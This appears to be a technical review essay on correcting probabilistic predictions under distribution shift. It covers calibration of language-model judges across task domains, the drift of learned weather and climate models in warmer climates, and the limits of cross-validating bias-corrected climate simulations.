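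*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) bounds a classifier's error rate in the target by the sum of two terms. One can check the first with only source labels and target inputs, and a version of multiaccuracy keeps it small if the inputs have not changed much. The second, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in a chosen family can reach. In general, one cannot estimate λ without target labels, so one must make an assumption about it. For example, if every label flips while the inputs stay the same, each classifier is wrong in the target exactly where it was right in the source, so λ is 1, but the unlabelled data do not change.

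### An audit of language-model judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In Afrin and Shihab's study, the judge model is given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and scores the candidate's correctness from 0 to 1. They asked whether a correction to these scores fitted on one kind of task still works on another. They used eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and computer code, with 40 questions in each.

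Eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters graded the answers of a small language model. Eight domains give each judge 56 ordered pairs of source and target, so the main experiment has 448 transfers. Four newer open judges add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Repeating the main experiment with another small model's answers brings the total to 1,176 transfers across 13 judges.

#### The accuracy gap

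A natural warning sign is a difference in accuracy, here the share of candidate answers that are correct. If the answers are right 70 percent of the time in the source and 40 percent in the target, one might expect the old correction to fail. Afrin and Shihab prove what the gap implies. The average size of the errors is never smaller than the size of the average error, so the calibration error in the target is at least the difference between the accuracy there and the average corrected score. If the correction matches the average in the source, this gives

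calibration error in the target ≥ accuracy gap − change in the average corrected score

If the average score falls from 0.7 to 0.6 in this example, the error is at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If it falls to 0.4 instead, the bound is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

A gap of zero between average score and accuracy does not show that the scores are calibrated. Suppose a judge scores half the answers 1/4 and the other half 3/4. In one target setting, each score equals the fraction of answers with that score that are correct. In another, three quarters of the answers scored 1/4 are correct, but only a quarter of those scored 3/4 are. The average score and the accuracy are both 50 percent in each setting, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

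In the main experiment, the gap correlated at 0.25 with how badly source-fitted Platt scaling did, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. For the second model's answers, the correlation was 0.09. In both experiments, the judge's Brier score on 16 labelled target cases better predicted how badly Platt scaling did. Afrin and Shihab turned the bound into a statistical test that rejects a correction when the bound implies that its error exceeds a tolerance. With 16 labels, the test rejected nothing. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected only 13 percent of the corrections it should have rejected.

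#### Controls and real transfers

Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the judges' real scores to check that each method works when its assumption holds. The table gives Brier scores in the target setting.

| Shift | Platt scaling fitted on the source | Correction without target labels | Correction with the true weights or frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
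| Covariate shift, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

Without target labels, the EM algorithm is used to correct label shift, and importance weighting is used for other shifts. Under strong covariate shift, importance weighting achieved the full improvement possible with the true weights. In the conditional control, which reversed the relation between score and correctness, no correction helped.

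Weighting also did nothing in the real transfers. A classifier using counts of words and word pairs separated source questions from target questions almost perfectly, because mathematics problems and requests for computer code share so little vocabulary. Every source question looked about equally unlike the target, so the weights were nearly the same after rescaling. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which would normally be a sign of healthy weights. Afrin and Shihab limit their conclusion to this way of representing text, since another might show more overlap.

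The next table compares the methods across the 448 main transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected judge had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected judge.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | one source domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | one source domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
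| EM for label shift | one source domain | +0.023 | 0.49 |
| Temperature scaling | one source domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | all domains except the target | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 |

Source-fitted Platt scaling has a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on target labels. The two differ in both method and fitting data, but most of the gap comes from the method, because temperature scaling fitted on the source already has a harm rate of 0.13, and its confidence interval overlaps widely with that of the target-fitted version. The 16 target labels matter much more for Platt scaling.

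Platt scaling probably transfers worse than temperature scaling because its shift parameter carries the source accuracy over to the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so the correction gave every answer about the same probability, close to the source accuracy. If the source accuracy is 0.9 and only 20 percent of target answers are correct, the Brier score is about 0.65. Temperature scaling can only move scores towards or away from 0.5, and a constant 0.5 always gives a Brier score of 0.25.

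The uncorrected judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5. The best correction lowered the average to 0.243, which is hardly better than that baseline.

#### Stronger judges, and the limits of the study

The four newer open judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had better scores before correction (0.299), and source-fitted Platt scaling made their scores worse on average and in 55 percent of the transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. The same correction worsened its score by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels improved it by 0.052 and never did harm. This fits the pattern among image classifiers, where a correction fitted on the source could hurt models that had little overconfidence to remove.

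The evidence about strong judges is thin because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only frontier model in the study, and newer models have since replaced it. With 40 questions per domain, each test uses only 24 answers, so only averages over many transfers are informative, and the 448 main transfers reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and domain. All the questions are in English. One judge gave no readable number for 21 percent of the answers, and the researchers recorded its score as 0.5 in those cases. The labels in two domains are rough because they come from word overlap and a small model's classification of borderline cases.

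#### Better probabilities, worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also tested a system that accepts an answer if the judge's score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. When they fitted Platt scaling on all the domains except the one in use, the share of accepted answers fell from 74 to 37 percent, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

For example, suppose a judge gives every answer in a new domain a score of 0.95, and 60 percent of them are correct. In the other domains, 45 percent of answers with this score were correct, so the correction lowers 0.95 to 0.45. The Brier score improves from 0.3625 to 0.2625, because 0.45 is closer to 0.6 than 0.95 is. But if a wrong acceptance has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5, accepting is better only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. The corrected score therefore leads to abstaining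 every time, for an average loss of 0.5, while accepting every answer would give 0.4.

Afrin and Shihab do not state their rule in full, but it must include more than these penalties. With 37 percent of answers accepted, the average penalty would be at most 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685, less than the reported 0.728. The direction of the effect does not depend on the exact penalties, since any rule with a fixed threshold can be affected in this way.

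Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so a new threshold can restore the original decisions. In the example, any threshold up to 0.45 does so. But we cannot tell from unlabelled answers whether 60 or 30 percent of them are correct, and if 30 percent are, abstaining would have been the right choice.

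## Can correction repair learned weather and climate models in a warmer world?

A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. Most are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), usually using only the years since 1979. Most learned climate models work the same way but run for decades.

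A model trained on data from 1979–2017 has learned from a climate centred on 1998, so present-day weather is already a mild distribution shift for it, and the weather of 2080 would be a severe one. Physical models also rely on formulas tuned to the recent past, but their core equations of motion hold in any climate, while the rules a network infers from data may not.

### Drift towards the training climate

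Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, all learned models, in three climates. Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 degrees colder than 2023. The weather of 2049 came from a detailed physical simulation in which the world is about 1.5 degrees warmer than in 2023.

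The forecasts were skilful in all three climates, and their typical error in 2049 was about the same as in 2023. But the global average temperature drifted over the ten days:

| Drift after ten days, in degrees | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 | about 0 | −0.4 |
| GraphCast | +0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

AIFS warms the cold year and cools the warm one, so it drifts towards its training climate in both cases. Pangu-Weather always cools, but more in 2049. GraphCast's average for 2049 is zero because cooling over land offsets warming over the tropical oceans. Over land, the pattern of cooling in all three models closely matched the pattern of warming between 2023 and 2049.

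A correction fitted in 2023 would add 0.3 degrees to the tenth day of Pangu-Weather's forecasts and leave AIFS unchanged. In 2049, both models' corrected forecasts would still be 0.4 degrees too cold. Part of this error arises because none of the three models represents sea ice. All three cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, where the 2049 simulation had lost much of its ice.

The same bias toward past climate appears in forecasts of recent weather. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared forecasts by Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet with ERA5 for five northern winters, from December 2020 to February 2025. Over land, nine-day forecasts were too cold by 0.45 degrees for FourCastNet and 0.07 degrees for Pangu-Weather. In most places the forecast temperatures matched the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. Forecasts that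 repeated the weather from nine days earlier had the right average climate.

The error also depends on temperature. FourCastNet's hottest tenth of forecasts was 0.91 degrees too cold, while its coldest tenth had almost no bias. Adding the average error of 0.45 degrees to every forecast would therefore leave the hottest ones about 0.46 degrees too cold and make the coldest ones too warm by about the same amount.

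Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, a learned climate model that receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. It was trained on 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022, and they tested it on 1996–2010. ACE2 was 0.35 degrees too cold over land in winter. Its training data included warmer years than these, so unfamiliar warmth alone can't explain the bias. A pull towards the average training year, about 1975, fits better. The bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most.

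### Eight climate models and warmer seas

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned climate models from six groups under common rules. The groups trained their models on ERA5 for 1979–2014, then simulated 1979–2024 from observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when particular events, such as large El Niños, took place.

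Most of the models matched the average climate of ERA5 better than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physical model included for comparison. This is partly because they had trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 had not. In 2015–2024, most of them were too cold. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models followed the extra warming of that decade more closely than the other three designs. (DLESyM had a slight advantage because its training data ran to mid-2016.)

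The groups also ran their models with all the seas 2 degrees warmer and 4 degrees warmer. There are no observations of such a world, but physical models agree that the land should warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came close to this. The ArchesWeather models warmed, but without the extra warming over land. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 warmed too little over the ocean and became colder over land, which is physically implausible.

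Sea temperature has no value on land, so some developers filled the gap with a constant that did not rise in the warm experiments. This may have contributed to the failures, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because ACE2.1 failed without such a constant and the ArchesWeather models did better despite having one.

### Record heat

Record-breaking weather tests the same weakness on individual days. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, HRES. It uses every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

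Most of the learned models predicted temperature better than HRES over all days, but HRES was better on record-breaking temperatures at almost every forecast range. The learned models' predictions were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the predictions. If a model predicts about 40 degrees both for a day that will reach 41 and for one that will reach 44, no remapping of its output can correct both forecasts.

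Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute the comparison. The learned models in the earlier study give one value per forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow has a 40 percent chance of reaching 42 and a 60 percent chance of reaching 37. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 39, which is below the record. HRES runs a single simulation, which will sometimes predict 42. Part of its advantage therefore comes from testing on days selected because a record fell.

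Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of this. They repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. Its lead was also widest at short range, where outcomes are least uncertain and averaging should matter least.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which give many possible outcomes for each forecast. They used two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's physical ensemble, for land areas in 2022. They also corrected the physical ensemble with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a descendant of the MOS equations of the 1970s. EMOS replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean μ and variance σ² depend on the ensemble's mean m and variance s²:

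μ = a + b × m + a seasonal term

σ² = γ + δ × s²

For example, an ensemble might have a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a record of 33 about a 0.1 percent chance. If past forecasts were half a degree too cold and their spread was too narrow, the correction might move the mean to 30.5 and widen the standard deviation to 1.5. The record would then have a nearly 5 percent chance.

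The team fitted the correction on 2018–2019 and applied it to 2022. The table gives the results for heat records. The first two columns are for forecasts made three days ahead, and the last gives the range across forecasts made half a day to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Brier score improvement over the raw physical ensemble | Records observed per record expected | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
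|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The correction turned an ensemble that predicted too few records into one that predicted too many. The corrected ensemble would look as good as the learned ensembles if judged only by how many records it missed entirely. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the bell curve has too much weight in its hot tail. The gap between the fitting years and 2022 may also have contributed.

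The ranking depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but they share only 317,268. The two learned ensembles lost most of their lead when scored against ERA5, and the physical ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some forecast ranges. The learned ensembles were ahead again, by 7 to 19 percent, when scored against 5,778 weather stations. This is good evidence that newer learned models handle today's record heat better than the physical ensemble of 2022. It is little evidence about a climate several degrees warmer, and the study does not rule out problems further beyond the training data.

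### Forecasts whose outcomes keep arriving

Weather services correct learned forecasts much as they correct physical ones. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) notes that ECMWF's physical and learned ensembles both often have systematic errors. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) uses EMOS to correct each model separately for every site and forecast range, then combines the models in a weighted average.

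Australia's Bureau of Meteorology tested whether its existing correction system would work without changes on AIFS, an AI weather model. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, used forecasts from March to July 2024 and checked them at 569 weather stations. For each grid point and forecast range, the system subtracts the average error of the previous 30 days, then adjusts the probabilities with a curve fitted to the same period. Correction improved the accuracy of AIFS about as much as that of two physical models, in some cases by more than a day's worth of forecast skill. Adding AIFS to a blend of the physical models improved the blend even where AIFS was the less accurate component.

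A 30-day correction window largely avoids the problem of a changing climate, since the climate hardly changes in a month. But the seasons do change, and some bias remained and varied with the forecast range. Trotta and colleagues suggest that delay is one reason. A ten-day forecast can't be checked until ten days after it is made, so the days used for correction are on average about 25 days earlier than the day being forecast, compared with about 16 for a one-day forecast. The test covered only the Australian autumn and winter.

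Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, use a correction that needs no assumption about the shift, provided that outcomes keep arriving. Take the range that should contain the temperature 90 percent of the time, and widen it by c degrees at each end. After each outcome, update c:

new c = old c + η × (miss − 0.1)

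where miss is 1 if the temperature fell outside the range and 0 if it did not, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 0.5, a miss widens the range by 0.45 degrees at each end and a hit narrows it by 0.05, so one miss balances nine hits. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

share of misses = 0.1 + (last c − first c) / (η × T)

Temperatures have limits, so c does too, and the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. If c rose by 5 degrees over 1,000 forecasts, the share of misses would be 0.11. (In practice, Asch and colleagues adjust which percentile of the ensemble marks each end, so that one step size suits every climate.)

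The uncorrected prediction intervals from GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM for 2022–2024 were mostly too narrow. The method corrected them separately for every location, variable and lead time. Within days, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals came to within one percentage point of the target, while the overall accuracy of the forecasts hardly changed.

The guarantee covers only the average over time, so if 10 of 100 forecasts miss, all 10 may be on the hottest days. On days above the 95th percentile of the local climate, the correction improved the temperature ranges but did not make them reliable, and it barely helped the rain ranges.

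The method also widens both ends equally, so it cannot remove a cold bias. If the forecast range is 20 to 26 degrees but the right one is 22 to 28, and temperatures follow a bell-shaped distribution, c settles at about 1.3. The corrected range then runs from 18.7 to 27.3, which is about 8.6 degrees wide instead of 6, and nearly all the temperatures that fall outside it are above it.

### Projections without outcomes

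A correction for a projection of the 2080s has to be fitted to past data and stay fixed, because no outcomes will arrive in time to update it. Such a correction helps learned models less than physical ones. A physical model makes errors over the historical record, and some of them have causes that will persist, such as mountains that are too low on its grid. A learned model has already been trained to reproduce the record used to fit the correction, so little error remains there to correct. Its errors appear later, as the climate moves away from that of the training years.

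Suppose a learned model has no bias in its training period but simulates only 80 percent of the warming. After 3 degrees of real warming, it simulates 2.4 degrees, and a trend-preserving correction leaves that unchanged. Plain quantile mapping multiplies the 2.4 by the ratio of the observed to the simulated spread. The models in Henn and colleagues' comparison typically had 2 to 10 percent too little day-to-day variability, so this would give 2.4 to 2.7 degrees. The improvement would be accidental, because the missing variability and the missing warming need not have the same cause. For a model whose land cools as the seas warm, the same multiplication would slightly strengthen the cooling.

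Fitting the correction to years withheld from training would at least reveal the error, but ten such years contain only a fraction of a degree of warming. Remedies that change the model are more promising. Landsberg and Barnes list two from earlier work: adding simulations of future climates to the training data, and rewriting the inputs so that their range changes less as the world warms. Rackow and colleagues propose giving weather models information about sea ice, the ocean and the land surface.

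### Generating several variables at once

Neural networks can also correct model outputs. A diffusion model can downscale coarse climate data into fine local maps by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the coarse data. It can generate several variables together, so it learns the relations between them from the training data instead of taking them from separate tables.

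*Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* (Kutsuna, Ishizaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model that downscales climate data for Japan to a grid 50 times finer in each direction. It produces daily mean, maximum and minimum temperature, precipitation and sunlight. In Tokyo's winter, sunny days have warmer afternoons and colder nights than cloudy days. Interpolating the coarse data and applying quantile mapping made sunny days colder both in the afternoon and at night, while the diffusion model got both relations right.

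Yet the system ends with quantile mapping, applied separately to each variable and place, and the table shows why. Drought overlap is the area in severe drought according to both the method and the observations, divided by the area in severe drought according to at least one of them.

| Method | Typical error in maximum temperature | Error in correlations between variables | Drought overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
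| Interpolation, then quantile mapping | 1.51 | 0.0114 | 0.26 |
| Diffusion alone | 3.43 | 0.0025 | 0.20 |
| Diffusion, then quantile mapping | 1.39 | 0.0025 | 0.32 |

The diffusion model captured the relations between variables, but the individual variables had systematic biases, and its drought maps were worse than those from simple interpolation. Quantile mapping removed most of the biases and, as expected, barely changed the correlations, because it mostly preserves the order of values. It slightly increased the error in daily precipitation.

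This experiment cannot show whether the system preserves a projected trend, because its coarse input was a reanalysis of past weather, not a climate projection. The same final tables would scale the warming in a projection just as they do for any other model.

Majumder, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Density correction for multivariate spatial fields of global climate model output*, replace the tables with a neural network. It learns the distribution of daily maximum temperature, and then that of rainfall given the temperature, for both the climate model and the observations. The method then matches ranks one variable after the other, as the vine method of Funk and colleagues does. They fitted the method to data from 1951–2000 and tested it on 2001–2014, using 25 grid cells in each of two regions of the United States. It reproduced the joint distribution better than quantile mapping did.

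They reject quantile mapping for projections because it distorts future change, and cite Maurer and Pierce, who found no clear advantage in keeping the model's trend. But they also use quantile mapping, with a smoother curve, as the first step of their own temperature correction at each location, so that step should alter trends in the same way. The 14 years held back for testing are too few to show how much.

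### Correcting a model while it runs

Scientists can correct a model during the simulation instead of adjusting its output afterwards. They first run the model while continually nudging it towards observed weather, and record the average nudge for each place and season. They then add these averages to the model's equations in a free run. *A temporary solution that might have to last*, an essay by one of the climate modellers who applied this method to long projections, argues against correcting the output afterwards because by then "the damage is already done".

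In a made-up example, a place is at −1 °C today and greenhouse gases will add 2 degrees. Once it passes zero, its snow melts and the darker ground adds another degree, so the real place warms by 3 degrees, from −1 to 2. A model that runs 3 degrees too cold goes from −4 to −2. Its snow never melts, so it warms by only 2 degrees. Adding 3 degrees to the output afterwards gives −1 and 1, which is right today but a degree too cold in the future. Adding the 3 degrees during the run starts the model at −1, so the snow melts and the model warms by the correct 3 degrees.

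Without the threshold, the two corrections would give the same answer. Correcting during the run matters when the model's response depends on its starting state, as with snow, sea ice or a storm track in the wrong place. It takes more computation because it requires rerunning the model, and it also assumes a stationary bias.

Three studies address the assumption that a model's biases stay the same as the climate warms. One found that many large-scale biases in climate models stay fairly constant even under very strong warming. Another treated a different climate model's simulation as the truth, so that the future was known, and the corrected models passed the test. Such a test can miss errors that all the models share. The third, published in 2019, before that test, applied the correction method to projections for Antarctica.

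In the hybrid model NeuralGCM, a conventional solver computes the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network adds the effects of smaller processes at every step. The network in effect corrects the solver as it runs, based on the current weather instead of the calendar. When Henn and colleagues tested models with the seas warmed by 4 degrees, NeuralGCM was one of the two designs that gave plausible warming over land. The other, DLESyM, is fully learned, so the physical solver may not be the reason for NeuralGCM's result.

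## How can one tell whether a correction has hidden an error?

The usual test of a correction is to fit it to some years of data and check it on others. Maraun and colleagues showed how weak this test is by applying it to a correction that makes no sense. They took daily temperatures over a patch of the Southern Ocean, on the opposite side of the globe from central Europe, and used quantile mapping to turn them into European winter rainfall. The warmest ocean day became the wettest European day, and so on down the ranks. They fitted the mapping to 1961–1980 and checked it on 1981–2000.

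The corrected maps of average and heavy rain had a realistic pattern, even though they were made from ocean temperatures. Those temperatures vary smoothly from place to place, whereas European rain depends on mountains and the distance to the sea. The whole pattern came from the tables of observed rainfall, one for each place. Even at the grid point near Venice, where average rainfall rose by 28 percent between the two periods while the matching ocean temperature fell by 0.29 degrees, the corrected distribution looked acceptable.

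### Why an absurd correction can pass

Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, explain the result with a short derivation. Let x₁ and y₁ be the simulated and observed averages in the fitting years, and x₂ and y₂ the averages in the test years. The correction subtracts the old bias, x₁ − y₁, from the new simulated average, which leaves

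residual bias = x₂ − (x₁ − y₁) − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (y₂ − y₁)

After an additive correction, the residual bias is the simulated change minus the observed change, so it doesn't depend on the model's original bias. If the model warms by 0.5 degrees between the two periods and the real place by 0.3, the residual bias is 0.2 degrees, whether the model started out 1 degree too warm or 20. For rainfall, where the correction is usually a ratio, the corrected average is wrong by the factor (x₂/x₁) / (y₂/y₁), where x and y are the simulated and observed averages in each period. With quantile mapping and bell-shaped distributions, the simulated change is multiplied by σ_obs/σ_mod, the ratio of the observed to the simulated standard deviation, before the observed change is subtracted.

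Tong and colleagues found almost no temperature bias left after correction in China's river basins in 2001–2015, but this result mainly shows that the corrected and observed changes since 1981–2000 were similar.

The simulated and observed changes would differ even if the model were perfect, because a free-running simulation has its own sequence of wet and dry decades. Suppose summer rainfall at some place has a year-to-year standard deviation of 20 percent and the years are independent. A 25-year average then has a standard error of 4 percent. The residual bias combines four such averages, two simulated and two observed, so chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 8 percent. A model that misses a real 5 percent increase in rainfall would be hard to tell from one that simulates it correctly. Slow ocean oscillations make the years less independent, which increases the role of chance.

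Maraun and Widmann illustrate the four possible outcomes with average summer rainfall from one global model, EC-EARTH. They fitted a correction to 1956–1980 and tested it on 1981–2005.

| Simulated rain from | Corrected to match rain in | Is the correction sensible? | Simulated and observed changes | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Børgefjell, Norway | the same place | yes | similar | passes, rightly |
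| Bodø, Norway | the same place | yes | model wetter, reality drier | fails, wrongly |
| Maputo, Mozambique | the Norwegian–Finnish border | no | similar | passes, wrongly |
| Belém, Brazil | northern Portugal | no | model wetter, reality drier | fails, rightly |

They consider the Norwegian corrections sensible because large weather systems bring most of the summer rain there, and EC-EARTH simulates those systems over Europe with only minor errors. At Bodø they also assume that the observed drying was a chance fluctuation and not a response to greenhouse gases. If that assumption were wrong, the failure would be justified. Their argument requires only that such a case be possible. They picked the places to illustrate each outcome, so the table does not show how often each one occurs.

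A full cross-validation, in which each period is used once for fitting and once for testing, is even less informative about the corrected mean. Swapping the two periods reverses the sign of the residual bias, so if the first test gives +8 percent, the second gives about −8 percent. If the periods are equally long, the average residual bias of a corrected mean is zero for every correction, however poor.

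### When held-out data do help

Held-out testing works for weather forecasts because each forecast is paired with an outcome. A correction that turned Southern Ocean temperatures into rain forecasts for Venice would fail the test because it would predict rain on the wrong days. Classifiers also have paired data, but testing on held-out source images shows only how well a correction works on the source distribution.

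Some climate data also follow the real weather over time, including reanalyses and regional models that take their large-scale weather from a reanalysis. Terink and colleagues corrected reanalysis data for 134 parts of the Rhine basin and checked the result on held-out years. The corrected temperatures were very good, but the corrected precipitation was worse than the uncorrected. Because the reanalysis follows the real sequence of wet and dry years, that failure is harder to attribute to chance.

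The test can also work for free-running models when the response to greenhouse gases is large compared with chance variation. In the tropics, most of that variation comes from El Niño and La Niña, which come and go within a few years, so a few decades of data may be enough. In the middle latitudes, the slowest oscillations last several decades, as long as the test itself. The test is more likely to work for temperature than for rainfall, and for averages than for extremes. Averaging over a larger area removes short-lived fluctuations but not the slow ones, which affect whole regions at once.

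Maraun and Widmann conclude that researchers should not use cross-validation to judge the correction of free-running simulations. This is right when the question is whether the correction makes physical sense, but held-out years can still expose faults in the fitting procedure, such as the jump that Berg and colleagues found at the ends of their fitting period.

### Properties that the correction did not fit

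Maraun and Widmann recommend testing properties that the correction did not adjust. Quantile mapping fits the distribution at each place but not the order of the days. Ocean temperatures change slowly, so the imitation rainfall for Venice would probably have far too many wet days in a row, and a plot of a single winter might show this. Other properties to test are the length of dry spells, the pattern of rain on individual days across neighbouring places, and the relation between temperature and humidity. One can also check the link to a known climate phenomenon, as with the extreme rain in Peru that did not cluster in El Niño years.

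Maraun and colleagues also recommend comparing the shapes of the simulated and observed distributions before making any correction. A large difference, like that between the distributions of daily temperature and daily rainfall, suggests that the model lacks an important process, in which case a correction is unlikely to be sensible.

These checks need observations of the property in question, and someone has to decide which properties matter. Fewer independent checks remain as corrections fit more properties. MBCn, for example, fits the relations between variables, so those relations cannot independently test it. Spuler, Wessel and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Adjustment and the Question of Usable Climate Information*, describe a study by Chandel and colleagues that replaced the climate model's output with random numbers. After correction, the random numbers had much the same statistics as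 the observations at each location. Spuler and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for multivariate methods, and they note that machine-learning corrections can be much harder to evaluate for the same reason.

A check against today's climate also misses any error that appears only in a different climate, as the misplaced storm track and the missing snow feedback did. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 10*, on regional climate, gives a related example. Statistical methods that predict local rainfall from large-scale weather can perform about equally well in today's climate but project opposite changes in rainfall, even when they differ only in their predictor variables. The projected change therefore needs a separate check for physical plausibility, either by an expert or against a more detailed model.

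### Treating one model as the truth for another

Nobody can observe the climate of 2080, but a simulation of it can stand in for the observations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one simulation and treat its past as the observed record.
2. Fit the correction so that a second model's past matches that record.
3. Apply the correction to the second model's future.
4. Compare the result with the first simulation's future, which played no part in the fitting.

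The comparison can run to 2100, when the response to greenhouse gases is much larger than chance variation, so it avoids most of the problem with held-out decades. Vrac and colleagues used this design to ask whether a correction should keep the past correlation between temperature and rainfall. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they fit a correction on several domains and test it on one they left out.

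Such tests have given mixed results on whether biases stay constant. Large-scale errors in circulation, energy and the water cycle mostly stay constant, but another study that the IPCC cites found that temperature errors change in proportion to temperature, as Gobiet and colleagues assume.

*Should we apply bias correction to global and regional climate model data?* (Ehret, Zehe and colleagues, 2012) reports on an early European study in which Maraun looked for the causes of changing biases. He found no changes caused by shifts in how often each type of weather occurs, but considerable changes caused by differences in how strongly models respond to greenhouse gases. For example, if the model standing in for reality warms by 4 degrees and the other by 3, correcting the mean leaves an error of −1 degree, however well the corrected output matched the past. Some other apparent changes in bias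 were only sampling error.

Tests with simulated futures have exposed a systematic fault in analogue methods, which predict local weather by finding the most similar day in the historical record and copying what happened then. The standard versions underestimate warming because the record contains no days like the hottest ones to come.

A correction can pass the test and still fail in reality if the two models share an error, such as missing the extra warming of mountains that lose their snow. Closely related models also tend to agree with each other more than with the real climate, which makes the test too easy. Vannitsem ran similar experiments with highly simplified systems and found that the quality of a correction depended on the system and on the source of the model's error, so he could not derive a general rule about how corrections behave as a climate changes.

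### Checking by condition or subgroup

An average can hide errors that cancel out, as it did for the two groups with a score of 0.7. Checking each group separately in the source data would have revealed the errors.

Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, applied this idea to temperature scaling and isotonic regression, splitting one dataset into four conditions, C1 to C4, and evaluating both corrections in each. The table gives the difference in Brier score (negative is better) and the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.2 and no other error, events given a 95 percent probability happen about 64 percent of the time.

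| Condition | Temperature scaling: Brier difference | Isotonic regression: Brier difference | Temperature scaling: slope | Isotonic regression: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score only in C3. Virdee writes that his first analysis, which pooled the conditions, hid this reversal and made the overall result look harmless. But the plain average of the four isotonic differences is +0.030, which is clearly harmful. The pooled average would be zero only if about 92 percent of the cases came from C3. If the conditions were of similar size, pooling would have hidden the improvement in C3 but not the harm elsewhere.

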